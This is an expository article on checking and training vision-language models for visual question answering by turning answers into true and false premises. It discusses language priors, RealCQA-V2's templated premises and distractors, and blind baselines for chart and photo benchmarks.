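# Checking and training visual question answering with true and false premises

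## Visual question answering and why a right answer is not enough

Visual question answering is the task of answering a question in words about an image. The image may be a photograph, a drawing or a chart, and the question may be about anything a person could find out by looking, such as a colour, a count or the tallest bar. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the open-ended form of the task. Its dataset has about 760,000 questions on some 250,000 images, and ten people answered each question. A system's answer earned full marks if at least three of the ten had given it, and a third of a mark for each person if fewer had. The systems of that time picked an answer from a fixed list. Their successors, vision-language models, take images and text and produce text, so they can explain an answer as well as give it, but most tests still mark only the answer.

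That is a problem, because a model can reach a right answer by a bad route.

### One chart question

An invented bar chart shows the share of seeds that germinated at different temperatures, with bars at 48 percent for 10 °C, 60 percent for 15 °C, 72 percent for 20 °C and 56 percent for 25 °C. Its vertical axis runs from 40 to 80 instead of starting at zero. The question is at which temperature the most seeds germinated, and the answer is 20 °C.

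Suppose a model wrongly assumes that the chart's axis starts at zero. The bar for 20 °C rises four fifths of the way up, so the model reads 64 percent instead of 72. The bar for 15 °C rises halfway, so it reads 40 percent instead of 60. The model still finds that 20 °C has the highest bar and answers correctly. This question cannot expose the mistake, because any misreading that keeps the bars in order leads to the same answer. Asking how many percentage points separate 20 °C from 15 °C would expose it, because the model would answer 24 instead of 12.

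Misreading a chart's axis can lead a model to a wrong answer, depending on the question. *Chart Deception in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives an example with two charts of the same data, one of which has its vertical axis upside down. Given the inverted chart, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reported a moderate decrease, but the data show a moderate increase.

A model could also answer the seed question without using the chart. It could infer 20 °C from gardening text in its training data, or guess among the four temperatures and be right one time in four. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study of novices who make charts with chatbots, lists as a known weakness of vision-language models that they may draw on knowledge from training instead of the visible evidence.

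Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Chartographer*, tested for this kind of failure by keeping the question and changing the chart. They rebuilt the charts behind 440 questions as plotting code, altered the data to make ten variants of each chart, and computed the new answers. One chart shows the ages at which people pursue various activities, and the question asks which of the "time wasters" lasts longest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered "Watching TV". It gave the same answer on a variant where that was wrong, and its explanation fitted the original chart better than the variant. On the hardest of the three sources, commercial models that had solved an original chart solved 58 percent of its variants, gave a new wrong answer on 33 percent and repeated the old answer on 9 percent. On the easiest source they solved 93 percent. A model may repeat an answer because it remembers a published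 chart or because it misreads the new one, and Jiang and colleagues say that their tests cannot separate the two.

How often does a right answer sit on top of a wrong reading? Lu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *CrossPanel*, put a number on it for scientific figures with several panels. They asked 15 models 251 multiple-choice questions, requested a brief explanation with each answer, and had another model, GPT-6 Astra, check the explanations against reference records that people had reviewed. The check covered four things:

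- whether the model picked the right object;
- whether it respected the experimental conditions;
- whether it followed its chosen object correctly from one panel to the next;
- whether it read the value correctly.

Depending on the model, between 8.42 and 56.64 percent of the correct answers came with an explicit factual error. In one case, InternVL3.5-38B chose the right option but reported a change of about −10 percentage points where the figure shows −6.

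The top of that range needs some care because the questions had four options and the model with the worst rate answered only 45 percent of them correctly, so a fair share of its correct answers may be guesses. The set of models also leans towards small and open ones. But the best performer, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, had the same problem to a lesser degree. Of its 190 correct answers, 16 contained an explicit error and another eight lacked full support. Requiring correct facts as well as a correct answer also changed the ranking. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat GPT-5.4 mini on answers alone, 72.11 percent to 71.31 percent, but lost by five points when the facts also had to be correct.

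### Language priors

Researchers have suspected almost since the task began that models answer questions without using the image. The early datasets contained many language priors, which are regularities in the wording of questions and answers that let a system guess the answer from the text alone. For example, "tennis" was the right answer to 41 percent of the questions that began "What sport is".

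*Yin and Yang* (Zhang, Goyal and colleagues, 2015) found that networks did about as well without the image as with it, even on yes-or-no questions, where one would least expect a prior to help. The test used 12,321 questions about clipart scenes from the VQA dataset. Answering "yes" every time scored 68.67. Giving the most common answer for a question's first four words scored 75.11. A neural network that received the question but no image scored 78.90. Two networks that also received the image scored 78.49 and 79.20, at best 0.30 points higher.

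These scores follow the VQA dataset's partial-credit rule, so they are not exactly percentages of right answers. "Yes" and "no" can both earn marks when the ten people disagreed, so the floor is above 50.

Such priors come largely from the people who write the questions, who look at a picture and ask about what strikes them. Zhang and colleagues found 22 questions beginning "are there leaves on", and answering "no" to all of them scored 98.18, because people seldom ask about the leaves of a tree in full leaf. Other priors came from the clipart library, which had no rain, so the answer to "is it raining?" was always "no". The same habits appear in questions about photographs. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) report in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that answering "yes" to every question starting "Do you see a", without looking at the image, scored 87 percent.

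A network trained on thousands of such questions picks up these habits better than a person can. In the original study by Agrawal and colleagues, people answering yes-or-no questions about photographs they could not see scored 67.60, while a text-only network scored 78.41. With the images, people scored 95.77, but a network that also received them scored only 80.50.

To fix this, Zhang and colleagues gave each question a second picture. Workers changed the original scene as little as they could to flip the answer between "yes" and "no", for instance by moving the sun out from behind a cloud. The table gives the results for networks trained on the original, lopsided questions. In the last column, a network scores only if it answers correctly for both scenes in a pair.

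| Network | Original test | Balanced test | Both scenes right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 78.90 | 65.98 | 0 |
| Question and whole scene | 78.49 | 65.89 | 3.20 |
| Question and relevant objects | 79.20 | 68.08 | 9.84 |

A network without the image scores zero by construction, since it must give the same answer for both scenes. A network with a respectable score on the ordinary test could tell the two scenes apart in only 9.84% of pairs. Training on balanced questions raised that to 34.73%, so the earlier training data contributed a good deal to the failure.

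Goyal and colleagues applied the method to photographs. Workers chose a similar picture for which the question had a different answer, and the accuracy of the best network tested fell from 60.36% to 54.22%. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) kept the same pictures but re-sorted the questions so that the most common answer to each type of question differed between training and test. The accuracy of a network of the same design fell from 60.97% to 34.39%.

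Those networks were tiny by present standards, and their scores are little guide to how a current model performs. Priors still help some newer models, though. Six of the models in *CrossPanel* scored 30 to 35 percent with the figure removed, where guessing would give 25. The paired design also remains useful, because if two cases share their wording and differ only in what the image shows, a system that ignores the image has to get one of them wrong.

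### Entailment, written reasoning and training

To check the route as well as the answer, one first needs a relation between an image and a sentence. An image entails a sentence if it gives enough evidence to conclude that the sentence is true. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Entailment*, turned this into a task with three labels. Write I for the image and h for the sentence:

- entailment: I ⊨ h, the image establishes the sentence;
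- contradiction: I ⊨ ¬h, the image establishes that the sentence is false;
- neutral: neither holds, and the image does not settle the matter.

The seed chart entails "the bar for 20 °C stands at 72 percent", contradicts "the bar for 20 °C stands at 64 percent", and is neutral on "the seeds were tomato seeds". The word "premise" has two meanings in this literature. Xie and colleagues call the image the premise and the sentence the hypothesis. More recent work on charts, such as *RealCQA-V2* (Ahmed, Setlur and Govindaraju, 2024), uses "premise" for the sentence, meaning a short statement that an answer relies on and that the image can confirm. From here on, "premise" has this second meaning.

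Replacing questions with statements does not by itself force a model to use the image, because the wording of a statement can also partly give away its label. Xie and colleagues built their dataset from an older text-only one and acknowledge that it inherited this known bias.

The statements to check often come from the model. Chain of thought is the practice of having a language model write out intermediate steps before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) showed that a large enough model does this after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the method raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 16 to 47 percent, and it has since become standard.

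A solution can contain wrong steps and still reach the right answer, even when no image is involved. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) prints a solution that miscopies a 0 from the problem as 17 but never uses that number. The solution then multiplies a second wrong number by zero and reaches the correct final answer, 0. A program that checks only the answer accepts this solution, while one that checks each step against the problem rejects it.

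This matters for training as well as testing. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give an already trained model inputs paired with the outputs they want, and adjust it to make those outputs more probable. If the desired output is only "20 °C", the model gets no instruction about the axis.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, each response receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. The reward is checkable if a fixed rule can compute it, such as 1 when the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Under that rule, the response that misread the seed chart's axis as starting at zero receives a 1 because its final answer is correct, so training reinforces the misreading along with the answer.

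A process reward model scores each step of a response instead of only its end. It could give a low score to the sentence about the axis if it can read the axis itself. Developers don't need a second model where a fixed rule can check the steps. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) trains chart models with such rule-based rewards and reports gains over supervised fine-tuning of 1 to 2 percent on familiar kinds of chart and 4 to 6 percent on unfamiliar ones.

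### Making the claims explicit

The method starts by writing down the claims that an answer relies on as premises, each small enough to be plainly true or false of the image. For the seed chart, the premises include "the axis starts at 40 percent", "the bar for 20 °C stands at 72" and "the bar for 15 °C stands at 60", and so on up to the comparison. Each true premise gets one or more false partners, called distractors, which change a single part of it, such as "the axis starts at 0 percent" or "the bar for 20 °C stands at 64". A model then judges every statement against the image. Its judgements can be used to score the model, to filter answers before anyone accepts them, or as examples and rewards for training.

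Replies to premises are easy to mark because each is "true" or "false", and a program can compare it with a stored label. Lu and colleagues, by contrast, needed a strong model to read 3,765 free-form responses and grade four aspects of each. The labels still need a source, which for charts is usually a record of the underlying data.

A wrong judgement about a premise also shows developers where the model went wrong. If it accepts the false premise "the axis starts at 0 percent", they know to work on how it reads axes. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) got this kind of diagnosis in *ChartR* by splitting chart questions into four to ten sub-questions. They found that the main bottleneck across twelve models was reading values off the chart, which they could not have learned from final answers alone.

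A pass is much harder to interpret. A model might pick out the false premises by their wording, as the text-only networks did with "are there leaves on". It might also judge every premise about the seed chart correctly when asked, yet still have produced "20 °C" from general knowledge about seeds rather than from the chart.

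## Turning an answer into premises

A premise must make only one claim, so that it can't be partly true. It must also be definitely true or definitely false, and the image must be enough to tell which. On the seed chart, "The bar for 20 °C stands at 72 percent" meets all three requirements, but "The seeds were tomato seeds" fails the last one because the chart doesn't show whether they were.

### Hard cases

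Many useful statements need rewording before they can be labelled true or false. "The seeds germinated well at 20 °C" has no truth value until we decide how many seeds count as "well". In RealCQA-V2, a dataset of premises about scientific charts, Ahmed and colleagues set cut-offs for vague words. A correlation is high and positive if it is above 0.5, and low and positive if it is above 0 and at most 0.5. The 0.5 cut-off is arbitrary, and nobody could tell 0.50 from 0.51 by looking at a scatter plot, but it lets a program compute a label.

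Approximate readings raise a similar problem. If the stored value is 72, "the bar for 20 °C stands at 73" is strictly false, but a careful reader could easily read it as 73. It is safer to write "between 70 and 74" and to keep the false versions well outside that range.

Some statements bundle several claims. One RealCQA-V2 template puts the lowest value, the highest value and the title of the vertical axis into a single sentence. If a model wrongly rejects this sentence, it may have misread any of the three, and we can't tell which from its reply. Splitting the sentence into three premises fixes this.

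A statement can also presuppose something that isn't there. The seed chart has no legend, so "the legend's second entry is blue" could count as false or as having no truth value. To avoid this ambiguity, one can first check "the chart has a legend" and ask about the entries only if that is true.

The hardest thing to decide may be whether the image shows enough to tell if a claim is true or false. Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds (2026), in *Atomic Visual Entailment*, had two vision-language models label statements about photographs as entailed, contradicted or neutral. Their best method for combining the models' replies recognised only 68.2 percent of the neutral statements, and neutral was the hardest label for every method they tried. The methods rarely confused entailed statements with contradicted ones. A dataset that allows only "true" and "false" avoids this difficulty if its builders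 have left out statements that the image can't confirm or rule out.

### Three sources of premises

Premises can come from the question, from a record of what the image contains, or from the model's own output. Premises from the question or the record test how well the model judges statements that somebody else supplied. Only premises from its own output test what the model itself said. For example, a model might write an answer that puts the start of an axis at zero, then correctly accept "the axis starts at 40 percent" when asked. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) splits the model's own response into claims and checks each one.

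Mahendru, Prabhu and colleagues (2017), in *The Promise of Premise*, extracted premises from questions. The premises of "What brand of racket is the man holding?" are that the picture shows a man, that it shows a racket, and that the man is holding the racket. If any of these is false, the question does not fit the picture, but the systems of the time would answer it anyway.

To extract such premises, Mahendru and colleagues adapted software for scoring image captions. It turns a sentence into a graph of objects, attributes and relations, and each part of the graph becomes a short tuple:

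- first order, an object: ⟨man⟩;
- second order, an object with an attribute: ⟨man, tall⟩;
- third order, a relation between objects: ⟨man, holding, racket⟩.

The software can't always separate what a question assumes from what it asks. "Is the little girl moving?" assumes there is a little girl and asks whether she is moving. "How many giraffes are in the image?" doesn't assume there are any giraffes, since the answer may be zero. Mahendru and colleagues therefore dropped questions about existence and number when they built their dataset of false premises.

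They also needed pictures for which exactly one premise of a question was false, and they had to be sure it was false. For objects they used COCO, a photo collection with labels for 80 fixed classes, where a missing label means the object is absent. Visual Genome has richer labels but no fixed list of classes, so a picture without the label "dog" may still show a dog that an annotator overlooked or called something else. So for attributes, they accepted only pictures that showed the same object with an incompatible attribute, such as green in place of red. They gave up on relations, partly because verbs lack clear opposites of this kind.

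The dataset has 53,911 cases, and about 93 percent of them concern only whether an object is present. In a manual check of 1,000 cases, 97.3 percent of the supposedly false premises were false. A small network that Mahendru and colleagues trained to spot false premises was right 61.12 percent of the time. The network was simple even for 2017, so its score doesn't show how well current models would do. Their best system for judging whether a whole question fitted the picture did better, reaching 75.31 percent, where guessing gives 50. Without the extracted premises, it reached 74.35 percent.

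A question's premises can all be true without determining its answer. For example, we can know that the man is holding a racket without knowing its brand. Similarly, "at which temperature did the most seeds germinate?" has the premise that the chart plots germination against temperature, but no premise about the height of any bar, so premises about the heights have to come from somewhere other than the question.

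### How RealCQA-V2 makes its premises

RealCQA-V2 takes its premises from a structured record of each chart. The charts come from papers in PubMed Central, an open archive of biomedical research. The construction has five steps.

1. Annotators marked the parts of each chart by hand: its type, text, axes, tick marks, legend and data points. They did this for a series of chart-reading competitions that began in 2019, and not every chart has every kind of annotation.
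2. The questions come from an earlier dataset. Ahmed, Jawade and colleagues (2023), in *RealCQA*, assembled 240 question templates with slots for the parts of a chart, such as "Is the value of [axis title] at [tick] less than that at [another tick]?" RealCQA-V2 uses the yes-or-no questions that need reasoning.
3. For each of these templates, Ahmed and colleagues wrote templates for the premises that a person would check on the way to the answer. These begin with the layout of the chart, move on to its data and end with the comparison that the question asks about. A language model called T5 then paraphrased them to vary the wording.
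4. A program fills the slots with names and values from the annotations. If a question concerns every month or any two ticks, this can produce a large number of premises.
5. A premise with the correct values gets the label "true". Putting some other item from the same chart into a slot gives a premise with the label "false", and the dataset has three of these for each true one.

The table lists the four types of premise and the number of true premises of each type in the 2024 version. Ahmed and colleagues call the comparison type "reasoning" and the arithmetic type "mathematical".

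| Type | What it covers | Example | True premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Chart type, axes, ticks, legend | The type of chart is line. | 67,443 |
| Data | Plotted values, maxima, counts of lines | In the chart, there are 4 lines. | 2,014,915 |
| Comparison | Relations between values | The median value at A is less than that at B. | 407,292 |
| Arithmetic | Steps of a calculation, such as a median or a correlation | The mean of X is calculated correctly. | 13,213 |

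The dataset has over ten million premises, including the false ones, spread very unevenly over roughly 28,000 charts. Only about 3,500 of the 19,000 training charts have data premises, but those charts average 500 each, plus 101 comparisons. The dataset therefore covers a few thousand charts in detail and most of the others only by their layout.

Each premise is written as an English sentence, a logical formula and a syntax tree, which is a diagram of how the formula's parts fit together. In a sample entry from cse-ai-lab, the group that hosts the dataset, the question is "Is the blue curve increasing after x=10?" and one of its premises is "The x-axis ranges from 0 to 20." Each premise has a tag for its type and a truth label.

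The arithmetic premises do worst on the three tests. "The mean of X is calculated correctly" refers to a calculation that is not in the image, so a model would need to know whose calculation is meant. Another template, which says that products of deviations exist, is true of any set of paired numbers. A third lists a set of numbers and names the middle one, so a reader can check it without the chart. Stating the result, as in "the mean of X is 4.2", would give the model something to check against the image.

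Quality control depends largely on the early steps, in which people annotate the charts and write the templates by hand. This is efficient, but an error in a template recurs in every premise made from it. Some of the templates published in 2024 contain errors. In one, the original wording is that the value at tick i is less than the value at tick j, but a paraphrase is that the difference of the values at i and j is greater than zero. If the difference is read in the usual way, as the first value minus the second, the paraphrase makes the opposite claim, and the program would still give it the original's label. A person comparing a sample of finished sentences with their charts would catch such a mistake.

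### One chart, from record to premises

Ahmed and colleagues illustrate their structure premises with a chart from Gobba, Dall’Olio and colleagues (2017), in *Work-Related Eye Injuries*, a study of 754 such injuries treated at a hospital in Modena, Italy, in 2014. The chart plots injuries by month, with one line each for agriculture, industry and services, and a fourth for all sectors together. Part of its record would look like this:

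| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Chart type | Line |
| Vertical axis | Number of work-related eye injuries, 0 to 100 |
| Horizontal axis | Month, January to December |
| Legend | Agriculture, Industry, Services, All sectors |
| All sectors, May | About 90, the highest |
| All sectors, August | The lowest |

According to the study's text, May accounted for 12 percent of all injuries, which is about 90 injuries. An annotator would read a more exact value off the line.

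One of the question templates, filled in for this chart, asks whether the number of injuries for all sectors was lower in August than in May. The chain for it could run as follows. The structure premises are among those that Ahmed and colleagues print for this chart, and the last two follow their templates, lightly reworded:

- The type of chart is line.
- The dependent axis is labeled as Number of work-related eye injuries.
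- The independent axis is labeled as Month.
- The chart contains a legend that differentiates between the 4 data series.
- The data series All sectors has values at August and May.
- The value for All sectors at August is less than that at May.

The final premise is the question turned into a statement, so judging it amounts to answering the question. As a formula it reads:

value(August, All sectors) < value(May, All sectors)

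The syntax tree has "less than" at the top and two branches, each holding a value with its month and series underneath. All correct paraphrases of the sentence share this tree, so a program can work with the claim and ignore the wording.

The same chart also shows how easily a premise can differ in meaning from its question. Another template produces questions about whether two series together exceed a third in every month. Checking this for industry and services against agriculture takes twelve comparisons, one for each month. But a paraphrase in RealCQA-V2 turns the question into a claim about totals across all months. That claim is true, since the yearly totals are 606 for industry and 98 for services, against 47 for agriculture, but it would stay true even if agriculture had exceeded the other two combined in some month.

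A premise can be false in the record and still pass any visual check. A possible example is the premise that the three sector lines add up to the line for all sectors. The sector totals come to 751, but the overall total is 754, because the sector was missing in three cases. If the top line includes those three, the sum falls short in at least one month, by three injuries at most. On an axis that runs to 100, that gap is close to the limit of what anyone could see.

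### Closed vocabulary and free text

A program can label the comparison of August with May by looking up two numbers and comparing them, because RealCQA-V2 has a closed vocabulary. Its premises can mention only parts of the chart that the annotations list, such as axis titles, tick marks and legend labels, and can relate them only in ways that have a fixed definition, such as "has the value" or "is the maximum". The record must also be complete for the parts in question. If the annotators have listed all four series and Mining is not among them, then "the chart has a series called Mining" is false. If the list were partial, the chart might still have that series. Mahendru and colleagues encountered the same distinction between complete and partial records with COCO and Visual Genome.

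Even with a closed vocabulary, a program has to compare the values before it labels a changed premise false, because a question can have more than one correct answer. Ahmed and colleagues found 1,421 such questions when they built the original RealCQA, for instance where two series shared the same maximum. If a program changes "the maximum is at May" to a month with an equally high value, the new premise is also true.

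Free text can express far more, but a person or a model has to label each claim. For part of their data, Atabuzzaman and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to label claims that another model had extracted from longer responses. One person reviewed 372 of the labels and agreed with 86 percent, so a difference of a few points between two models on a set labelled this way may not mean much.

Splitting free text can also lose claims. Vethiappan and colleagues had three language models break statements into atomic facts, and one of the researchers checked 100 statements for each model. The facts covered everything in the original for 88, 90 and 96 statements. A splitter also can't recover claims that aren't in the text. If a model answers "20 °C, because it has the highest bar", splitting won't produce a premise about where the axis starts, even though the model may have misread that.

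Splitting a statement can also lose context. "A person is walking their dog while skating" becomes a claim about walking a dog and a claim about skating, which could then be true of different people. Vethiappan and colleagues had a model judge each fact in isolation, then labeled the whole statement entailed if every fact was entailed, contradicted if at least one was contradicted, and neutral otherwise. Compared with judging the statement whole, this corrected 468 errors but introduced 644 new ones on a test set of 17,901 examples. When the model saw all the facts together, accuracy was 75.7 percent, against 75.4 percent for the whole statement. Splitting alone did little to improve accuracy here, and is more useful for showing which part of a statement failed.

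Finally, free text has no natural unit for a claim. Vethiappan and colleagues told their splitter to keep the subject, verb, object and place together if they form one event. By that convention, 63.6 percent of the test statements were a single fact, and a finer convention would have found more facts. The choice affects any score that counts premises. A model that gets one sentence right and another wrong scores 50 percent, but splitting the correct sentence into three premises and leaving the wrong one whole raises its score to 75 percent. RealCQA-V2 is also uneven, since its template for the vertical axis contains three claims and its template for the chart type contains one.

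### Sub-questions and false assumptions in questions

A premise is either true or false, unlike a sub-question such as "What is the type of chart?", which asks for a missing piece of information. Answering that question is harder for a model than judging the premise "the type of chart is line", because the model has to produce the answer instead of accepting or rejecting one. But the replies are harder to mark, since "line", "line graph" and "time series" might all be acceptable. Ahmed and colleagues wrote their structure premises as both statements and questions, and used the questions to test how well a model extracts the parts of a chart.

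Another kind of test hides a false statement inside a question about something else. For the seed chart, the question could be "Given that the axis starts at zero, which bar is the highest?" The model has to notice the error about the axis without being asked to check for it.

In *Judge Before Answer*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) generate such questions automatically from photographs. A vision-language model picks out a fact of a given type from the image and writes a short caption that includes it. A language model then replaces the fact with an incorrect one and writes a question that assumes the incorrect version. For comparison, it also writes questions that assume the true fact. The facts fall into thirteen subtypes on three levels: perception, such as colours and numbers; cognition, such as spatial relations and emotions; and reasoning, which covers logic and common sense. If the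 first model misidentifies something in the photograph, its error carries over into the dataset.

Four open models scored between 62.4 and 75.9 percent overall. These scores, together with the precision figures Li and colleagues report, imply that half the questions had a false premise and that the models missed many of them. LLaVA-OneVision accepted about 93 percent of the true premises but caught about 31 percent of the false ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the strongest of the four, caught about 64 percent of the false premises, and a version of it that Li and colleagues trained for the task caught about 70 percent.

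All four models did best on the reasoning level. That may be because a premise that violates common sense sounds wrong even to someone who can't see the picture. If so, those scores are weak evidence that the models used the picture.

A false assumption doesn't always make a question unanswerable. The answer to the seed question above is still 20 °C, wherever the axis starts. *MMOOC* (2026) includes yes-or-no questions that the model should answer despite a false premise. A model could also object too often, so *CAER* (2026) pairs each question that has a false premise with one that has none. It measures how often a model accepts the false premise and how often it refuses the ordinary question.

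A model that rejects a false premise when asked about it directly may still accept the premise when a question assumes it. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) measured this effect for false claims in questions without images. With its reasoning turned off, the open model GPT-OSS 20B responded correctly to 72.7 percent of the claims at the weakest level of presupposition and 15.5 percent at the strongest. With a medium amount of reasoning, its accuracy still fell from 78.8 to 29.6 percent.

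## Matched distractors

A model tested only on true premises could get a perfect score by answering "true" every time. Training only on true premises also lets a model fit the data without using the images.

Some models come close to giving the same answer every time. *COREVQA* (Chintapatla, Choji and colleagues, 2025) asked models to judge 5,608 statements about photographs of crowds. LLaVA-NeXT accepted 99.68 percent of the true statements, but it also accepted about 83 percent of the false ones, judging from its other scores. Janus Pro did the opposite, accepting under 2 percent of the true statements. It still scored 72.31 percent overall because 72.1 percent of the statements were false.

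So a test also needs false premises, and these should be matched distractors. A matched distractor is a false premise so similar to its true partner in form and plausibility that a model can tell them apart only by looking at the image. For example, a model has to look at the seed chart to reject "the bar for 20 °C stands at 64 percent", but it can reject "the bar for 20 °C stands at July" without looking.

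### What a distractor needs

Take the true premise "the bar for 20 °C stands at 72 percent". A good distractor for it meets four requirements:

- It changes one part. "The bar for 25 °C stands at 64 percent" changes two, so if a model accepts it, we can't tell whether the model looked at the wrong bar or misread the height.
- It keeps the form and type. A percentage replaces a percentage, and the sentence is otherwise the same.
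- It is as plausible as the true premise to someone who can't see the image. A height of 64 percent passes, but 340 percent doesn't.
- It is certainly false. A height of 73 percent is too close to the true value.

When the false captions in an image-caption matching test are implausible, a model can do well without seeing the images. Many of these tests made false captions by rule, for instance by swapping two words, which produced sentences like "The grass is eating the horse." In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave the captions to two models that never saw the images, one that rates plausibility and one that checks grammar. On nine of ten tasks, these models beat the best versions of CLIP, a widely used model that scores how well a caption fits an image.

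If only the false captions contain "not", a model can also identify them by that word, so Hsieh and colleagues left negated captions out of their dataset. Negating the meaning of a claim may be safer. *MEVER* (2026) did this with claims about charts in scientific papers, and its model scored about 53 percent when given only the claim, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

It is harder than it looks to guarantee that a distractor is false. Changing "child" to "girl" in a caption does not make it false if the child is a girl. Labels can also be wrong because the annotations they come from are wrong. *RePOPE* (2025) rechecked POPE, a popular test of whether models can tell if an object is in a photograph, with answers taken from COCO's labels. The errors were spread unevenly across the parts of the test, and correcting them noticeably changed the ranking of models.

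### Decoys in multiple-choice questions

Even a distractor that meets all four requirements can be recognizable as wrong, because a model can learn which phrases tend to be wrong across the whole dataset. Chao, Hu and Sha (2017), in *Being Negative but Constructively*, found this problem in Visual7W, a dataset of questions about photographs. Each question has one right answer and three wrong ones, which they called decoys. People wrote the decoys after seeing the question and the right answer, but not the photograph.

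Chao and colleagues trained a small network on the four answer choices without the question or the photograph. It picked the right answer 52.9 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. With the question and the photograph as well, it reached only 65.7 percent.

The network could do this because the people writing decoys rarely chose phrases that were right answers to other questions. Each right answer appeared as a decoy 7.2 times on average, compared with 10.7 for an even mix. A rule that only counted how often each phrase had been right or wrong in the training data scored 48.73 percent. Nobody would notice the imbalance by reading a few questions, since each decoy looks fine on its own.

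Chao and colleagues proposed three rules for decoys. A decoy should fit the question as well as the right answer does, be equally likely to be a right answer, and fit the image, for example by naming something in it. To follow the second rule, they reused right answers as decoys, taking three from similar questions and three from other questions about the same photograph. The accuracy of the network that saw only the answers then fell to 17.7 percent, compared with 14.3 percent for guessing among seven options.

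The other two rules are hard to satisfy together. If the question is "What vehicle is pictured?" and the photograph shows a train, the only phrase that fits both is "train", which is the right answer. When all the decoys came from the same photograph, the question alone was enough to rule them out. A network given only the question and the answers scored 84.1 percent, and adding the photograph didn't improve its score.

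### RealCQA-V2's false variants

Many distractors in RealCQA-V2 have this weakness, because they use items from the same chart regardless of type. A program makes them by changing a value, a tick mark, a legend label or a comparison operator. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the false versions stay plausible because they use the same templates and paraphrases as the true ones, and that superficial cues in the wording are not enough to reject them.

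Changing the operator in a true premise can make a good distractor. For the chart of eye injuries, "the value for All sectors at August is less than that at May" becomes false if "less" is changed to "greater", and neither version sounds odd. Changing the month needs more care. Replacing August with July leaves the premise true, because May has the highest value.

The structure premises fare much worse. These are some of the false variants that Ahmed and colleagues print for the same chart:

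| Premise about | True version | False versions |
|---|---|---|
| Chart type | line | heatmap; bar; scatter |
| Title of the vertical axis | Number of work-related eye injuries | 8; July; March |
| Title of the horizontal axis | Month | 30; 8; 2 |
| Number of series in the legend | 4 | 65; January; 1 |
| Labels on the horizontal axis | the twelve months | January; 82 |

The chart types are well matched, but anyone could reject "the dependent axis is labeled as July", or a legend with "January" data series, without seeing the chart. Of the 26 false variants printed for this chart, perhaps four would look credible to a reader with only the text. One may not be false, because January is among the labels on the horizontal axis and a model could reasonably accept a premise that names only that label.

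"Month", the title of the same chart's horizontal axis, would have been a better false title for the vertical axis, because rejecting it takes some understanding of which axis is which. A chart often has several items of one type, such as two axis titles, four series or twelve months, so finding a distractor that fits both the sentence and the image is easier with charts than with photographs.

The printed list covers only structure premises, which make up 28 percent of the test premises, so it doesn't show how good the other distractors are.

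To guard against label errors, a program checks that every item in a premise exists in the chart's record and that numbers fall within the chart's range. Neither check would catch the problem with January. Reviewers also audited 5 to 10 percent of the chains, initially agreed on 78.96 percent of them, and settled the rest by discussion. The audit led to changes in 12 percent of the templates, but correcting a template does little to prevent an error that arises only on a particular chart.

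### What the text-only check can mean

A blind baseline is the score of a model that sees the text but not the image. Ahmed and colleagues report that their blind baselines, including a classifier that reads only the premises, "remain near chance". They give two figures, 51.3 and 48.7 percent, next to the split of 25 percent true and 75 percent false labels, without saying what the two figures measure. There are at least three possibilities:

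- They are the overall accuracies of two baselines. In that case both did far worse than always answering "false", which would score about 75 percent. A classifier trained on these labels should at least have learned that "false" is the more common one, so a score near 50 would say more about the classifier than about the premises.
- They are the shares of "true" and "false" among the classifier's replies. The figures do add up to 100. But a classifier that replied "true" to 51.3 percent of the premises could have been right anywhere from 24 to 74 percent of the time.
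- They are the accuracy on true premises and the accuracy on false ones. Their average is then exactly 50, which is what a judge would get by ignoring what the premises say.

Only the last of these would support the claim that the text gives no clue to whether a premise is true, and it is hard to reconcile with the printed examples. Suppose a classifier could tell true from false for every structure premise by its wording and had to guess on the rest. If three quarters of the structure premises are false, as in the whole dataset, its accuracy averaged over true and false premises would be about 64 percent. So the classifier actually tested may have been too weak to find the cues, or the distractors in the test set may be better than the printed ones.

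A stronger check would train the blind model on the test's own text. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, split a test into five parts, train a language model on the questions and answers from four, score it on the fifth, and repeat so that each part is scored once. On two benchmarks with template-based questions, this training raised the model's blind score by 17.9 and 13.1 points.

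Templates don't prevent leaks, because the words that fill the slots can still reveal the answer. In the CV-Bench benchmark, for example, some questions ask which of two objects is closer, and books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mentioned them. A model trained on RealCQA-V2 without the images could similarly learn that "July" is never the title of a vertical axis.

Testing a blind model without training it first can miss such patterns. An untrained model scored 25.5 on the multiple-choice questions of the other template-based benchmark, VSI-Bench, and 24.2 on MMStar, whose designers had selected questions that need the image. These scores are similar, but training raised the VSI-Bench score by 13.6 points and the MMStar score by only 5.4.

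### Distractors written by models

A language model can write more natural distractors than a template can. For SugarCrepe, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite true captions into false ones, and people removed any that were accidentally true. The researchers then dropped examples until the true and false captions scored higher equally often on their models of plausibility and grammar.

This removed the cues that those two models could detect, but not others. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) tested SugarCrepe with other blind models. The grammar model used for the filtering scored 52.7 percent on average, close to guessing. Two closely related models scored about 68 percent, and a different language model scored 79.5 percent. One cue was length, since shorter captions tend to have a higher total probability. Where ChatGPT had made a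 caption false by adding to it, choosing the caption with the higher total probability was right more than 90 percent of the time.

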